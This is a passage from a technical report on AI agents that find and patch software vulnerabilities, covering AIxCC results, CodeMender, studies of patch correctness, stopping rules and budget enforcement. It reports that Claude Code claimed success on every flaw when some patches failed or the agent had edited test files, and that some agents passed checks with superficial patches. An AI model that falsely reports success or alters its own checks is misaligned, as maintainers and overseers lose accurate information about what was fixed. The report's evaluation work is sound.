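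The competitors found 22 flaws that the plain fuzzers missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to language models. FuzzingBrain's results support this explanation because the system added almost nothing except models to basic fuzzing, yet found several of the 22.

Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the change showed the models roughly where to look. In other cases, the models could work out what an input had to look like, for example when the flaw was in code that handled data after it was decompressed or decoded. If the picture viewer stored its captions in compressed form, a random edit would usually produce data that the viewer couldn't decompress, so the data would never reach the caption reader. A model can read the code and write a script that makes a long caption, compresses it correctly and puts it in the file.

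The figures imply that the competitors together found 32 of the 34 flaws within reach of the plain fuzzers. Individual systems missed many more of these, often for mundane reasons:

- Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 megabytes each, enough to exhaust some machines' disks or memory.
- Some projects departed from the usual OSS-Fuzz setup, which stopped the systems' tools from starting properly.
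- One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. Systems that ran each input once threw away valid PoVs, while the organisers ran each one 100 times.
- An integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d needed a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Buttercup handled it.
- Five overflows in shadowsocks-libev were in the same function, so some systems dismissed them as duplicates.

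Better models would not automatically fix these problems, because the software around the model caused them.

Both the competitors and the plain fuzzers missed seven flaws. Two were in curl, a program for transferring data, and triggering them required encryption or a series of exact calculations that the models kept getting wrong. The other five were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where a single harness led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. An easily triggered flaw could stop the program before it reached the deeper ones, and two hangs are hard to tell apart. Fixing the first flaw during the search might have let the search reach the deeper ones, but no team tried it.

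### Results in late 2026

The models the finalists used most included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are now several generations old. In Google DeepMind's results from late November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 88.3%. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in real software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*). These scores aren't directly comparable with AIxCC's 86%, because that figure combines the results of seven systems working on different flaws.

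Models are worse at working out what an attacker could do with a flaw. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro but 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can determine if a flaw is exploitable. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 42.0% on the same test. Google ran these tests without guardrails, so customers may see lower results if their model refuses some security work.

Progress also extends beyond C and C++, the only languages that CyberGym covers. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a success rate above 70% for its specialised security model on an internal test covering 20 programming languages.

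Google still uses repeated attempts, as it did in Naptime. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, explain that CodeMender can call a small, cheap model several times and combine the results into one report. They compared three models on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gave each the same number of calls. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, including ten that neither of the other models found. Ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Flash Cyber also kept finding more as the number of calls rose. Nobody knows how many flaws V8 contains, so unlike the AIxCC results, these figures can't show what share the models missed.

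## How fixes are written and checked automatically

Once an agent has a PoV, it can use the same input to test a patch. Zhang and colleagues report that all seven AIxCC finalists built their patching around one loop, in which the system finds the cause of the failure, writes a patch, checks it, and tries again if a check fails. CodeMender works similarly. The loop needs no human help, but many of the patches that pass its checks are wrong.

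### From a crash to a candidate patch

The agent starts with the source code, the PoV and the sanitizer's report, which gives the line where the illegal memory access happened. The mistake that caused it may be somewhere else. For example, after the picture viewer's developer raises the file loader's limit to 256 bytes, the sanitizer will point to the caption reader. An agent that looks no further will probably add a check there that rejects anything over 64 bytes, which stops the overflow but also undoes the developer's change. An agent that traces the length back to the loader can see that the caption reader should reserve 256 bytes instead.

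Four finalists (Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish) had a separate component for diagnosing the cause of a vulnerability, so that a model could work on the cause alone before any patch was written. Shellphish also ranked possible causes without a language model, by a weighted vote among static analysis reports, crash traces and other clues. The three finalists without such a component left the diagnosis to the part of the system that wrote the patch.

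*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a typical version of the remaining steps. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) gives the agent a fresh copy of the project for each run, so a bad edit can't damage the original. After every edit, software outside the model does three things in order:

1. It compiles the patched program with a sanitizer.
2. It reruns the PoV.
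3. It runs the project's existing tests.

If a patch fails any of the three checks, the agent receives the error output and edits the code again. The run ends when a patch passes all three, or after 150 turns.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that systems respond when a patch fails. A fixed workflow adds the failed patch and its logs to the prompt and repeats the same steps. A single agent considers the failure along with what it has already seen and chooses its next action, such as searching the code again or making a small correction. In a multi-agent system, one agent studies the failure and sends the work back to the stage that seems to have gone wrong, such as the diagnosis.

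A system can also hand the job to a different agent. Team Atlanta had eight patching agents, and *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team scheduled them. Each worker ran its agents one after another until one produced a patch that passed the checks. During development, the team noticed that some fast agents tended to stop a crash by deleting a function or returning from it early, and that these patches passed on projects with few tests. Starting every agent at once and taking the first passing patch would often have favored these agents over more careful ones, so the team ran the careful ones first.

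Team Atlanta also used its patches to recognise duplicate crashes. It reran each new PoV on the versions it had already patched, and started another repair only if none of the patches stopped the failure. This works well when the patches are right, but if a patch fixes only half of a flaw, a PoV for the other half looks like a new flaw. The system therefore checked whether each later patch also handled the earlier PoVs, and merged the two if it did. Kim and colleagues warn that this can produce one sprawling patch for several unrelated problems.

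Team Atlanta's system patched 31 of 43 vulnerabilities in the final, compared with 84 of 92 in the team's own tests. One of its patches, for a flaw in PDFBox that the organisers had not planted, was identical to the one the project's maintainer adopted.

A patch can also fix flaws that the system never triggered. The five overflows in shadowsocks-libev all repeated the same mistake, and three teams patched some of them without a PoV. Two of those teams had systems that needed a PoV to start a patch, but these systems recognised the pattern while fixing another instance.

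### What each check can show

Kim and colleagues call a patch plausible if it compiles, stops the PoV and passes the project's tests. They call it correct only if it removes the cause of the vulnerability and keeps the program working as intended. No automatic check can establish this for a large program. Some systems add optional checks that can rule out more wrong patches, but these also have gaps.

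| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | The patched program compiles | Whether the patch fixes anything |
| Rerun the PoV | This input no longer triggers the flaw | Other inputs that reach the same flaw |
| Run the project's tests | The behaviour they cover still works | Any behaviour they don't cover |
| Rerun several PoVs | The known routes to the flaw are closed | Routes that nobody has found |
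| Fuzz the patched program | A short search found no crash | Rare crashes, and wrong results without a crash |
| Ask a model to judge | A model found no fault in the change | Mistakes that the judge also makes |

The picture viewer patch that rejects only a caption length of 200 would pass the first three checks. A few minutes of fuzzing would probably expose it, because a fuzzer that started from the PoV would soon try 201. FuzzingBrain and Shellphish both fuzzed their patched programs, Shellphish for five minutes each. But fuzzing would not expose the patch that deletes captions, since a program without captions has no caption overflow. If the project's tests never display a caption, only a reader who knows what the program is for will notice that the patch is wrong.

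A second language model can review the patch. Team Atlanta used a model to check whether a patch fixed the root cause and followed the planned repair. Shellphish used one to look for superficial fixes and side effects in all its patches, and FuzzingBrain did the same for patches it had written without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). This kind of review can catch mistakes that never cause a crash, but it doesn't prove that a patch is correct, and the reviewing model may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the patch.

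Teams also saved time on checks. Team Atlanta and FuzzingBrain tested against a single PoV while writing a patch and added more PoVs only before submission. BugBuster skipped the projects' own tests.

A weak check can do lasting damage. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that blocks the PoV but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. That goes too far when attackers are already using the known input, since blocking it at least delays them. But a maintainer who merges such a patch will normally close the report, and then nobody is looking for the rest of the flaw. According to the paper, developers also increasingly train models on agents' successful attempts. If the check counts superficial patches as successes, the next model learns to write them.

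### How CodeMender works

CodeMender has a wider set of checks than most of the finalists had. It uses a debugger and a source code browser to find the cause of a flaw, like the other agents, and Popa and Flynn list five further kinds of analysis:

- static analysis
- dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs
- differential testing, which gives two versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results
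- fuzzing
- SMT solvers, which determine whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions

A solver can give a stronger answer than a test. In the picture viewer, an agent could ask the solver whether any caption length passes the new check and still exceeds the reserved memory. If the solver finds none, that result covers every possible length, whereas a PoV covers only one. The result is reliable only if a person or program has correctly translated the code into the conditions the solver checks.

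CodeMender also has special-purpose agents, including a critique tool that uses a language model to compare the original code with the modified code and look for anything the patch might have broken. In one case Google describes, a model acting as judge checked whether a function still did the same job after an edit. It found a difference, and CodeMender revised the edit. Popa and Flynn give no figures for how often these tools catch a bad patch or wrongly reject a good one.

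Examples of CodeMender's fixes show the agent investigating beyond the crash report. In one, the report described a buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements while reading a file. The final patch changed only a few lines. In another, the flaw concerned how long an object stayed in memory, and CodeMender had to modify the project's own system for generating C code.

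Besides repairing single flaws, CodeMender can rewrite code so that a whole class of flaws becomes harmless. Google demonstrated this on parts of libwebp, the image library with the overflow that an attacker had used against iPhones. The agent added annotations that specify how much memory belongs to each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address). With the -fbounds-safety setting, the compiler then adds a check wherever the program uses that memory. In the picture viewer, a single repair would add one length check to the caption reader. Annotations could also protect the title and thumbnail readers, including from mistakes nobody has found yet.

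Popa and Flynn say that the annotations would have made the flaw behind the iPhone attack unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. An oversized caption would fail the added check, which might still stop the program, but the attacker could no longer overwrite the neighbouring memory.

Unlike a single repair, rewriting changes many lines that were working, and there is no PoV to show whether each change was useful. An annotation can also cause compiler errors or break a test. CodeMender corrects these errors by itself but depends on the tests and the judge to confirm that nothing else has changed.

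Open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes by October 2025, including some in codebases of up to 4.5 million lines. This is good evidence that CodeMender can write patches that maintainers want. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches their researchers or the maintainers rejected, so the success rate can't be calculated from their figures. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* still cited 72 fixes. Google also uses CodeMender on its own systems, according to its *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, so a count of open-source fixes leaves out part of CodeMender's work.

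In the version connected to OSS-Fuzz, the agent explores several explanations for a crash in parallel before it writes a patch. Kilian and Ingram say that Google then checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. The service covers only memory flaws in C and C++, for which a sanitizer can usually detect whether the failure still occurs. The managed version for companies adds a model that checks whether a patch follows the customer's own rules and leaves its business logic intact. A language model can't guarantee either, although Infosecurity Magazine writes that this check guarantees both.

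### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how many plausible patches are incorrect. They gave two fairly simple agents the flaws that the organisers had planted in the AIxCC final, along with working PoVs and sanitizer reports. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal security-patching agent that could search the code but had no separate diagnosis step. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and each ran three times on every flaw.

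Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that had compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). The review took two person-weeks. Claude Code had correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws and MultiRetrieval 31. Most of these were textbook cases in which the sanitizer's report directly identified the problem.

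The rejected patches went wrong in several ways:

- **Symptom suppressed:** Some programs hung because a loop never ended. The agent put a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty logic that kept the loop going.
- **Incomplete fix:** A faulty function released some memory but left behind a pointer to it. The agent cleared the pointer in one place that called the function, so every other caller remained exposed.
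- **Changed behaviour:** A program that unpacks archives needed to check that links inside an archive didn't lead outside the destination folder. The patch also rewrote relative links as absolute ones, so they could stop working if the user moved the folder.
- **New bug:** An agent removed a line that released memory. The original crash stopped, but the program now held on to memory it no longer needed.

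Other mistakes came from not knowing the subject. Network packets often include a stated length, and some patches for Wireshark relied on that number instead of the length the program had verified, repeating the picture viewer's original mistake in code meant to fix it.

The finalists' systems produced correct patches for 16 flaws that had defeated both simple agents. Their accuracy, meaning the share of submitted patches that the organisers accepted as accurate, varied enormously:

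| Team | Patch accuracy | Points for patches |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 100% | 54.3 |
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 100.9 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 101.6 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 68.8 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's perfect record partly to strict filtering, including the five minutes of fuzzing, and partly to which flaws it patched. Shellphish earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patches, so its caution may have kept it from submitting some good ones. The two lowest figures came from bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably because the two systems responsible wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a typical patch was wrong, especially as the rules counted surplus working patches as inaccurate.

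The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program or have a model reflect on failed attempts. These checks were not enough by themselves. FuzzingBrain also fuzzed its patches and was the least accurate of the five. Bad patches also made other submissions fail. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final failed because the patch didn't work, and the other had linked the wrong items.

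For seven of the Java flaws, neither the finalists nor the simple agents produced a valid patch. Four of the seven were infinite loops, which give an agent much less information than a crash at a known line.

Reviewers can disagree with a program's maintainers about what it should do, so it helps to check patches with tests the maintainers wrote. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 209 old flaws from 20 projects, all flaws for which the developers had added a new test with the fix. They ran three patching systems on every flaw, five times with GPT-4.1 and five times with Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and passed the old tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new ones.

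One of the flaws was in range, a function in the programming language PHP that makes a list of numbers or letters. Asking for a range from the number 9.9 to the text "0" caused a crash. Under PHP's specification, the function should treat such a mixture as numbers and count down from 9.9. The developers' patch does this, but the AI patch returns an error requiring the first value to be text. Both patches prevent the crash and pass all the old tests, but the AI patch would break any program that relied on the documented behaviour.

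The new tests can reject sound patches, because some require an exact error message that a sound patch might word differently. They can also accept incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that had passed and found 172 incorrect ones that merely bypassed a check. Adding those to the 1,250 brings the share of wrong patches to 48%.

The wrong patches were concentrated in certain flaws. For 28% of the flaws, every plausible patch from every system was wrong, while for 31% every one was right. More attempts would help little with the first group, since the loop stops at the first plausible patch and can't detect that it is wrong. Missing null checks and overflows on the stack had especially high error rates. Yu and colleagues suspect that these flaws have such familiar fixes that a model adds the usual check without finding out what caused the bad value.

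### Results with newer models

Xu and colleagues tested different system designs on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC's delta scans, using two models from the second half of 2025. They gave the systems a proof of vulnerability (PoV), the tests and the change that had introduced the flaw.

| Design | Flaws patched with GPT-5 | Flaws patched with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
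| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialised agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

The general coding agent did best, although the others had tools made for patching. Xu and colleagues think it helped that the agent could revise its plan and explore the code like a developer. But with only 19 flaws, a difference of three is not conclusive. A patch counted as correct if it stopped the PoVs and passed the tests, a standard that many wrong patches met in the earlier studies, so some of the 16 might fail a human review.

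Claude Code reported success on all 19. When the researchers ran the full tests themselves, they found that three of those reports were false, because either the patched program failed a test or the agent had edited the test files. This is a good reason to run the checks outside the agent and to keep the tests where it can't change them.

A flaw in ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, shows how an agent can stop too early. One function counted the colons in a server's address, but it started every search at the beginning of the address, so it kept finding the same colon and never finished. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 changed the function to start each search after the previous colon. Claude Code judged its first edit sufficient and stopped without trying all the proofs of vulnerability (PoVs).

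Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of the password manager company 1Password, later ran a much larger test called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"). 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 6,480 attempts to patch six serious vulnerabilities in software that included Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made half of the attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made the other half. The researchers varied the tools available to the model and the accuracy of the prompt's information about the flaw.

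Keith Hoodlet, one of the study's authors, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the researchers chose six flaws less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They also chose flaws that needed changes in several places. The models could still look for the official fixes online, and the researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have done so.

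The remaining 6,080 patches fell into these groups, with the finer split of the failures coming from TechRadar's *Shock horror*:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
- 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw.
- 2.3% fixed the flaw but added another.
- 2.2% did not fix the flaw and added another.

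The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked access to dangerous code without making the code safe. In Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text that the program would run as an expression. Both models' patches often neutralised particular characters in the text. A robust fix replaces the part that runs expressions with a restricted version, so it doesn't matter which characters get through. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* puts the share of robust fixes at 17%.

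Even with a correct description of the flaw and how to fix it, the success rate was only 31%, compared with 15% with a wrong description. The security blog flyingpenguin quotes a far higher figure from the study's paper, 65.0% with correct guidance, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Either way, a wrong diagnosis early in the loop makes a successful fix much less likely.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is a furious attack on the study, but it draws attention to serious problems with the grading. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and their grades matched those of the human researchers only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained an off-by-one error (a limit that is wrong by one), and the graders noticed it in 24. They had instructions to treat the official fix as correct, and that fix contained the same error until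 the kernel's maintainers corrected it. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design had moved the flaw elsewhere, and many of those received a clean grade.

Correcting these errors would lower the models' success rate to below 26%, but the graders may also have rejected sound patches, so the true rate is unclear. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that people would do better. The kernel maintainers also got their own first fix wrong.

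The 26% also isn't a general failure rate for AI patches, because 1Password chose flaws that are hard to fix and used default settings with cost limits. It acknowledges that these settings and limits may have reduced the models' performance. It also counted every patch, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues counted only those that had passed the automatic checks.

*PatchBench* (2026) shows the gap between plausible and correct patches more clearly, because it applies increasingly strict checks to the same work. It has 213 tasks from 32 real projects. The best three agents stopped a single PoV in more than 97% of tasks. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% when the test included several PoVs, and to roughly 50% when it also checked that the program still behaved as intended. Even these scores may be too high, because the agents seemed to reproduce some official patches from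 memory.

Newer models have become very good at writing patches that stop a given crash, but there is little sign that a plausible patch from a publicly available model is much more likely to be correct than it was in early 2025. The studies use different flaws and standards, so they can't rule out some improvement. The strongest models may already be better. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), a survey from November, rates patching as "expert" only for models that companies restrict to selected partners, and as "capable" for public ones. It gives the "expert" rating for finding flaws even to models that anyone can download.

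## When a run stops and what keeps it working for days

A repair has a natural end because the agent can stop once its patch passes the automatic checks, although some patches that pass are still wrong.

Nothing within a search for vulnerabilities shows that it is complete, because finding no more flaws doesn't prove that none are left. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a whole class of flaws, but more searching can't, so something outside the search has to end it.

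A run can stop once it has found every flaw only if somebody already knows what the flaws are. When Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzers on the AIxCC challenges, each run ended after six hours or as soon as it had found every planted flaw. They could use the second rule because they had the organisers' list of flaws, and a maintainer has no such list.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for running the AIxCC systems on an ordinary machine. In one of its proposed uses, a project's build pipeline submits a code change and gets back either a PoV or "confirmation of no bugs". But a search that ends without a PoV shows only that it found no bugs in the time it had, not that none exist.

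### The rules in use

Public systems stop for a variety of reasons, and each rule can cut off something useful:

| Rule | Example | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 6 or 12 hours per challenge in the AIxCC final | A search that is still finding flaws |
| Time limit per flaw | 30 minutes in Team Atlanta's system | Repairs to programs that build slowly |
| Limit on attempts | Ten evaluations for one of Team Atlanta's agents | A repair that needs an eleventh |
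| Exhausted budget | OSS-CRS rejects further requests to language models | Any work that needs a model |
| Completed pass | A CodeMender scan of one folder | Flaws that the agent read past |
| Manual stop | A user ends an OSS-CRS run | Whatever the user didn't wait for |

A run can be worth continuing after the agent has covered everything it was asked to cover, because a language model can miss a fault in code it has read, and a second pass over the same files may catch it. In Google's test on V8, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding more issues as the number of calls rose.

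Using up a budget may end only part of a run. In OSS-CRS, when the language model budget runs out, a fuzzer that doesn't need a language model can continue until the deadline.

Another approach is to stop when further attempts no longer produce new results. Kim and colleagues ran five of Team Atlanta's patching agents repeatedly on the same 92 flaws and tracked how many each had patched in total. On the fifth run, only one agent patched a flaw it had not patched before. The researchers still settled on five runs, partly because of the cost. This is a reasonable way to limit patching, where successes can be checked and counted. It works less well for a search, because a long stretch without a find may only mean that the remaining flaws are harder to find.

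Chin and colleagues adapted Team Atlanta's bug-finding programs to run on a single machine and ran them for a fixed 24 hours on each of eight open-source projects. The programs found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. The paper doesn't list when each bug was found, so it's unclear whether a shorter run would have done as well or a longer one better.

Google has published much less about how long its agents run. Readers can learn little about a real search of a program like SQLite from the 16-step limit in Project Naptime's benchmark tests or the four-minute sample run in CodeMender's manual. Google hasn't said how long a typical Big Sleep search lasts, what ends one that finds nothing, or how many failed patches CodeMender writes before it stops. So outsiders who hear that Big Sleep found nothing in a project can't tell how thoroughly it searched.

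### The timetable of the AIxCC final

The final lasted 142.7 hours, almost six days, and the organisers released the challenges in seven phases. All the challenges in a phase started together, and a system could have up to eight open at once. Each challenge had its own deadline, so a system had to stop working on one when its time ran out and start on the next. Nobody was there to restart a system if it crashed.

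The teams had practised for this in three unscored rounds. According to Team Atlanta's report *ATLANTIS*, the first round set two challenges and allowed 48 hours for each. By the third round, a system could have eight challenges open at once, with the same 6-hour and 12-hour limits as the final. The rounds exposed faults in the teams' systems and the organisers' infrastructure in time to fix them.

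In the final, most teams sent the bulk of their submissions in the first quarter of each challenge, which is the first 90 minutes of a delta scan or the first three hours of a full scan. The teams had designed their systems to be quick because submissions lost value by the minute, so the early submissions don't show that the remaining time was useless.

Some systems waited on purpose before they submitted riskier work. Three teams wrote patches for suspected flaws that they couldn't trigger, and all three held these patches back:

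- Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes, and submitted them only if its patches for proven flaws had been succeeding.
- FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had gone.
- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

Delaying a patch gives the rest of the system time to find a PoV that can test it. Shellphish held back ordinary patches too, for at least an hour, so that it could choose the smallest set that covered all its PoVs. An hour's delay lowered a patch's score by at most half a point out of six.

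### Thirty minutes to patch Wireshark

Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, because many repairs had to share the same machines. The team's earlier tests suggest that this was ample time. On 34 flaws from the third practice round, its agents produced 192 patches that passed the checks, and only seven took longer than 30 minutes. For every flaw, at least one agent finished a patch in time. However, the team had tuned its agents on these flaws, and the nine projects that contained them were all much smaller than Wireshark.

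Every system in the final failed to patch one of the Wireshark flaws, an unchecked array index, but MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's agents, patched it in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues blame the time limit. An agent has to rebuild the program to test each patch, and they measured a build time of 7 minutes 39 seconds for this version of Wireshark.

Three builds fit in thirty minutes, with 423 seconds (about seven minutes) left over. The agent would have to read the code, write three patches, rerun the PoV and run the project's tests in that time. If it also had to build the original program to reproduce the crash, it would have time for only two patches.

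Even that is optimistic, because the researchers timed the build on a machine with 128 processor cores, and Team Atlanta's patching machines had 32. If the build took four times as long on a quarter of the cores, it would need 1,836 seconds, and the agent's half hour would run out before it had tested a single patch. Build times rarely scale that exactly, and Team Atlanta also reused parts of earlier builds, which cut build times for C projects by 55% on average. But Zhang and colleagues say the build alone used up most of the half hour, which suggests the agent got one attempt at best.

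Mongoose, by contrast, builds in 17 seconds, so more than 100 builds would fit into the same half hour. MultiRetrieval would probably reach its limit of ten evaluations long before time ran out. Whether a time limit is long enough therefore depends on how long the project takes to build.

The limit did little damage overall. Team Atlanta had PoVs for 11 of the planted Wireshark flaws and patched 10. This flaw was probably the one it didn't patch.

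### The systems that were still running at the end

Trail of Bits and Theori finished second and third, but the organisers' records show no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase of the final, or from Theori's after the fourth. Neither had run out of money, since each had spent less than half of its cloud budget and less than half of its model budget. Lacrosse's system exhausted its machines' resources and crashed after its flood of PoVs for a single flaw. Team Atlanta's system ran through all seven phases.

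Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability, along with accuracy, decided the ranking. The organisers had deliberately made many of the later challenges easy to search, including those based on Wireshark. A system that was still running by then could score points without clever techniques. The researchers estimate that a system that only applied basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

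However, the breakdowns can't explain all of Team Atlanta's lead. The organisers released 47 of the 63 planted flaws in the first two phases, seven in the third and nine after that. A system could earn up to 12 points for finding a flaw, patching it and linking the two, plus a few more for judging alerts. Trail of Bits therefore missed at most about 120 points by going silent, but it finished 173 points behind. Team Atlanta already had a visible lead late in the second phase.

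The breakdowns may well have decided second place. Trail of Bits beat Theori by 8.7 points, fewer than a system earned for promptly finding and patching one late flaw.

Systems also lost points to smaller faults while they were running. BugBuster came second for PoVs but scored only 14.2 points for patches because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them. Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for every challenge based on POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

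### PatchIsland

Most automated repair tools take one flaw, try to patch it and exit. Kim and colleagues designed Team Atlanta's patching subsystem, PatchIsland, to sit next to fuzzers that run for days and to deal with crashes as they arrive. A program called the coordinator manages the work, and four workers run the patching agents:

1. When a PoV arrives, the coordinator first tests it against the earlier patches to weed out duplicates.
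2. If the crash is new, the workers start on it in parallel, each trying its own agents in turn.
3. The coordinator takes the first patch that passes the checks, without waiting for the other workers.
4. It then tests this patch on the crashes still in the queue and removes any that the patch has fixed.

The coordinator may miss a better patch if it takes the first valid one. But if it waited to compare every worker's patch, a single stalled worker could delay the repair indefinitely.

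The coordinator and the workers run in separate containers, so any of them can crash and restart without affecting the others. The team also grouped the agents by model provider, so when one provider limited the rate of requests, workers using another provider's models could continue.

The backup agents worked in the final. One agent failed because a tool it used to navigate code didn't start, and MultiRetrieval sometimes hit a rate limit, but other agents produced the patches instead. In the team's laboratory tests, the first-choice agent made 91% of PatchIsland's successful repairs, so the backups mattered mainly for hard cases and such breakdowns.

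The researchers also ran two rival patching systems on the same 92 flaws. PatchIsland patched 84, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 57 and Theori's RoboDuck 16. Errors such as a broken build stopped the rivals on 8.7% and 21.7% of the flaws, but never stopped PatchIsland. The comparison is probably unfair to RoboDuck, since Theori got credit for 20 correct patches in the final. The researchers had to separate each patcher from the larger system around it, which may have removed something it needed.

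Duplicates are a serious problem in a run that lasts for days, because a fuzzer can trigger the same flaw repeatedly. Team Atlanta's system allowed at most ten patch requests for each combination of fuzzer and sanitizer, so a volume of PoVs like Lacrosse's 1,200 could not have overwhelmed the patching agents. Of the 122 PoVs that the team recovered from the final, PatchIsland recognised 65 as duplicates by testing them on patched programs. Another 17 came from two flaws that it failed to patch, so it could not identify the duplicates among them this way.

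This method can go wrong if a patch hides flaws other than the one it targets. For one flaw that the organisers hadn't planted, PatchIsland's patch caught the error and returned an empty result, leaving the faulty code unchanged. Such a patch could also hide a different flaw that raises the same error, and the coordinator would then discard that flaw as a duplicate. In the final, incorrect patches led PatchIsland to discard three further PoVs, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that all three were duplicates.

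PatchIsland's coordinator had no backup, so the team kept it as simple as possible. It still failed on systemd, whose source code includes a link to a file that may not exist. PatchIsland checks the dates on a project's files because an odd date can stop an archive from unpacking, and this check failed on the broken link. The coordinator never finished starting up, so PatchIsland produced no patches for three systemd flaws that the team's fuzzers had already found. In the laboratory, it patched all four flaws planted in systemd.

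## Compute and model budgets, and what a fix costs

A system that runs for days spends money throughout, mostly in very small amounts. According to Carney, the seven systems in the AIxCC final sent 1.9 million requests to language models for $82,000, an average of about four cents each, so no single request would have looked like a mistake. To limit the total, software outside the agents has to add up the cost of every request and refuse new ones once the budget is spent.

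### How OSS-CRS enforces a budget

Chin and colleagues examined the finalists' code and found that all seven teams had written their own software to track and limit model spending. Their framework, OSS-CRS, handles this for every system that runs on it. A user lists the systems in one configuration file and gives each a set of processor cores, an amount of memory and a model budget in dollars. One sample file gives part of Team Atlanta's bug-finding software five cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and $100. Another gives a patching agent that uses Claude Code six cores, the same amount of memory and $10.

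The operating system enforces the limits on cores and memory. Without them, a fuzzer could take over every core and slow down everything else on the machine. Recompiling the project to test a patch also uses the agent's own cores and memory, so an agent that tries dozens of patches can't take resources from the others.

The operating system can't limit spending on models that run on the provider's machines. OSS-CRS therefore puts a proxy between the systems and the model providers. At the start of a run, it creates a separate access key for each system. The proxy uses the key to identify the system that sent a request, forwards the request to the provider, and adds the cost to that system's total. Once the total reaches the budget, the proxy rejects further requests with that key. The operator's keys for OpenAI or Anthropic stay in the proxy's settings.

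Spending can slightly exceed such a cap, because the price of a request depends on the length of the reply. The proxy in OSS-CRS is LiteLLM, an open-source program that five of the finalists also used. In an example from LiteLLM's *Budget Routing*, the budget is a trillionth of a dollar, but LiteLLM refuses a request only after spending has reached 0.07 cents. Anthropic's limits for companies work similarly, checking the limit before a request and counting the cost afterwards. In Classmethod's *I tried setting up a spending limit in Claude Enterprise*, spending reached $3.13 under a $3 limit for this reason. A system with many agents could overshoot by more, since dozens of requests may be in progress when the total reaches the limit.

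A system that has used up its model budget can still fuzz, rebuild a program, rerun a PoV, run the tests and submit what it has already found. Each system has its own key, so after a bug finder has spent its $100, a patching agent can still spend its own $10 on the crashes found so far. If the patching agent runs out first, later crashes will go without fixes. The sample patching agent has no time limit by default, so its $10 budget may be all that stops a hopeless repair before the whole run ends.

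A company that already has its own proxy can connect OSS-CRS to it instead, but usage is then capped only if that proxy enforces a cap.

### What the AIxCC teams spent

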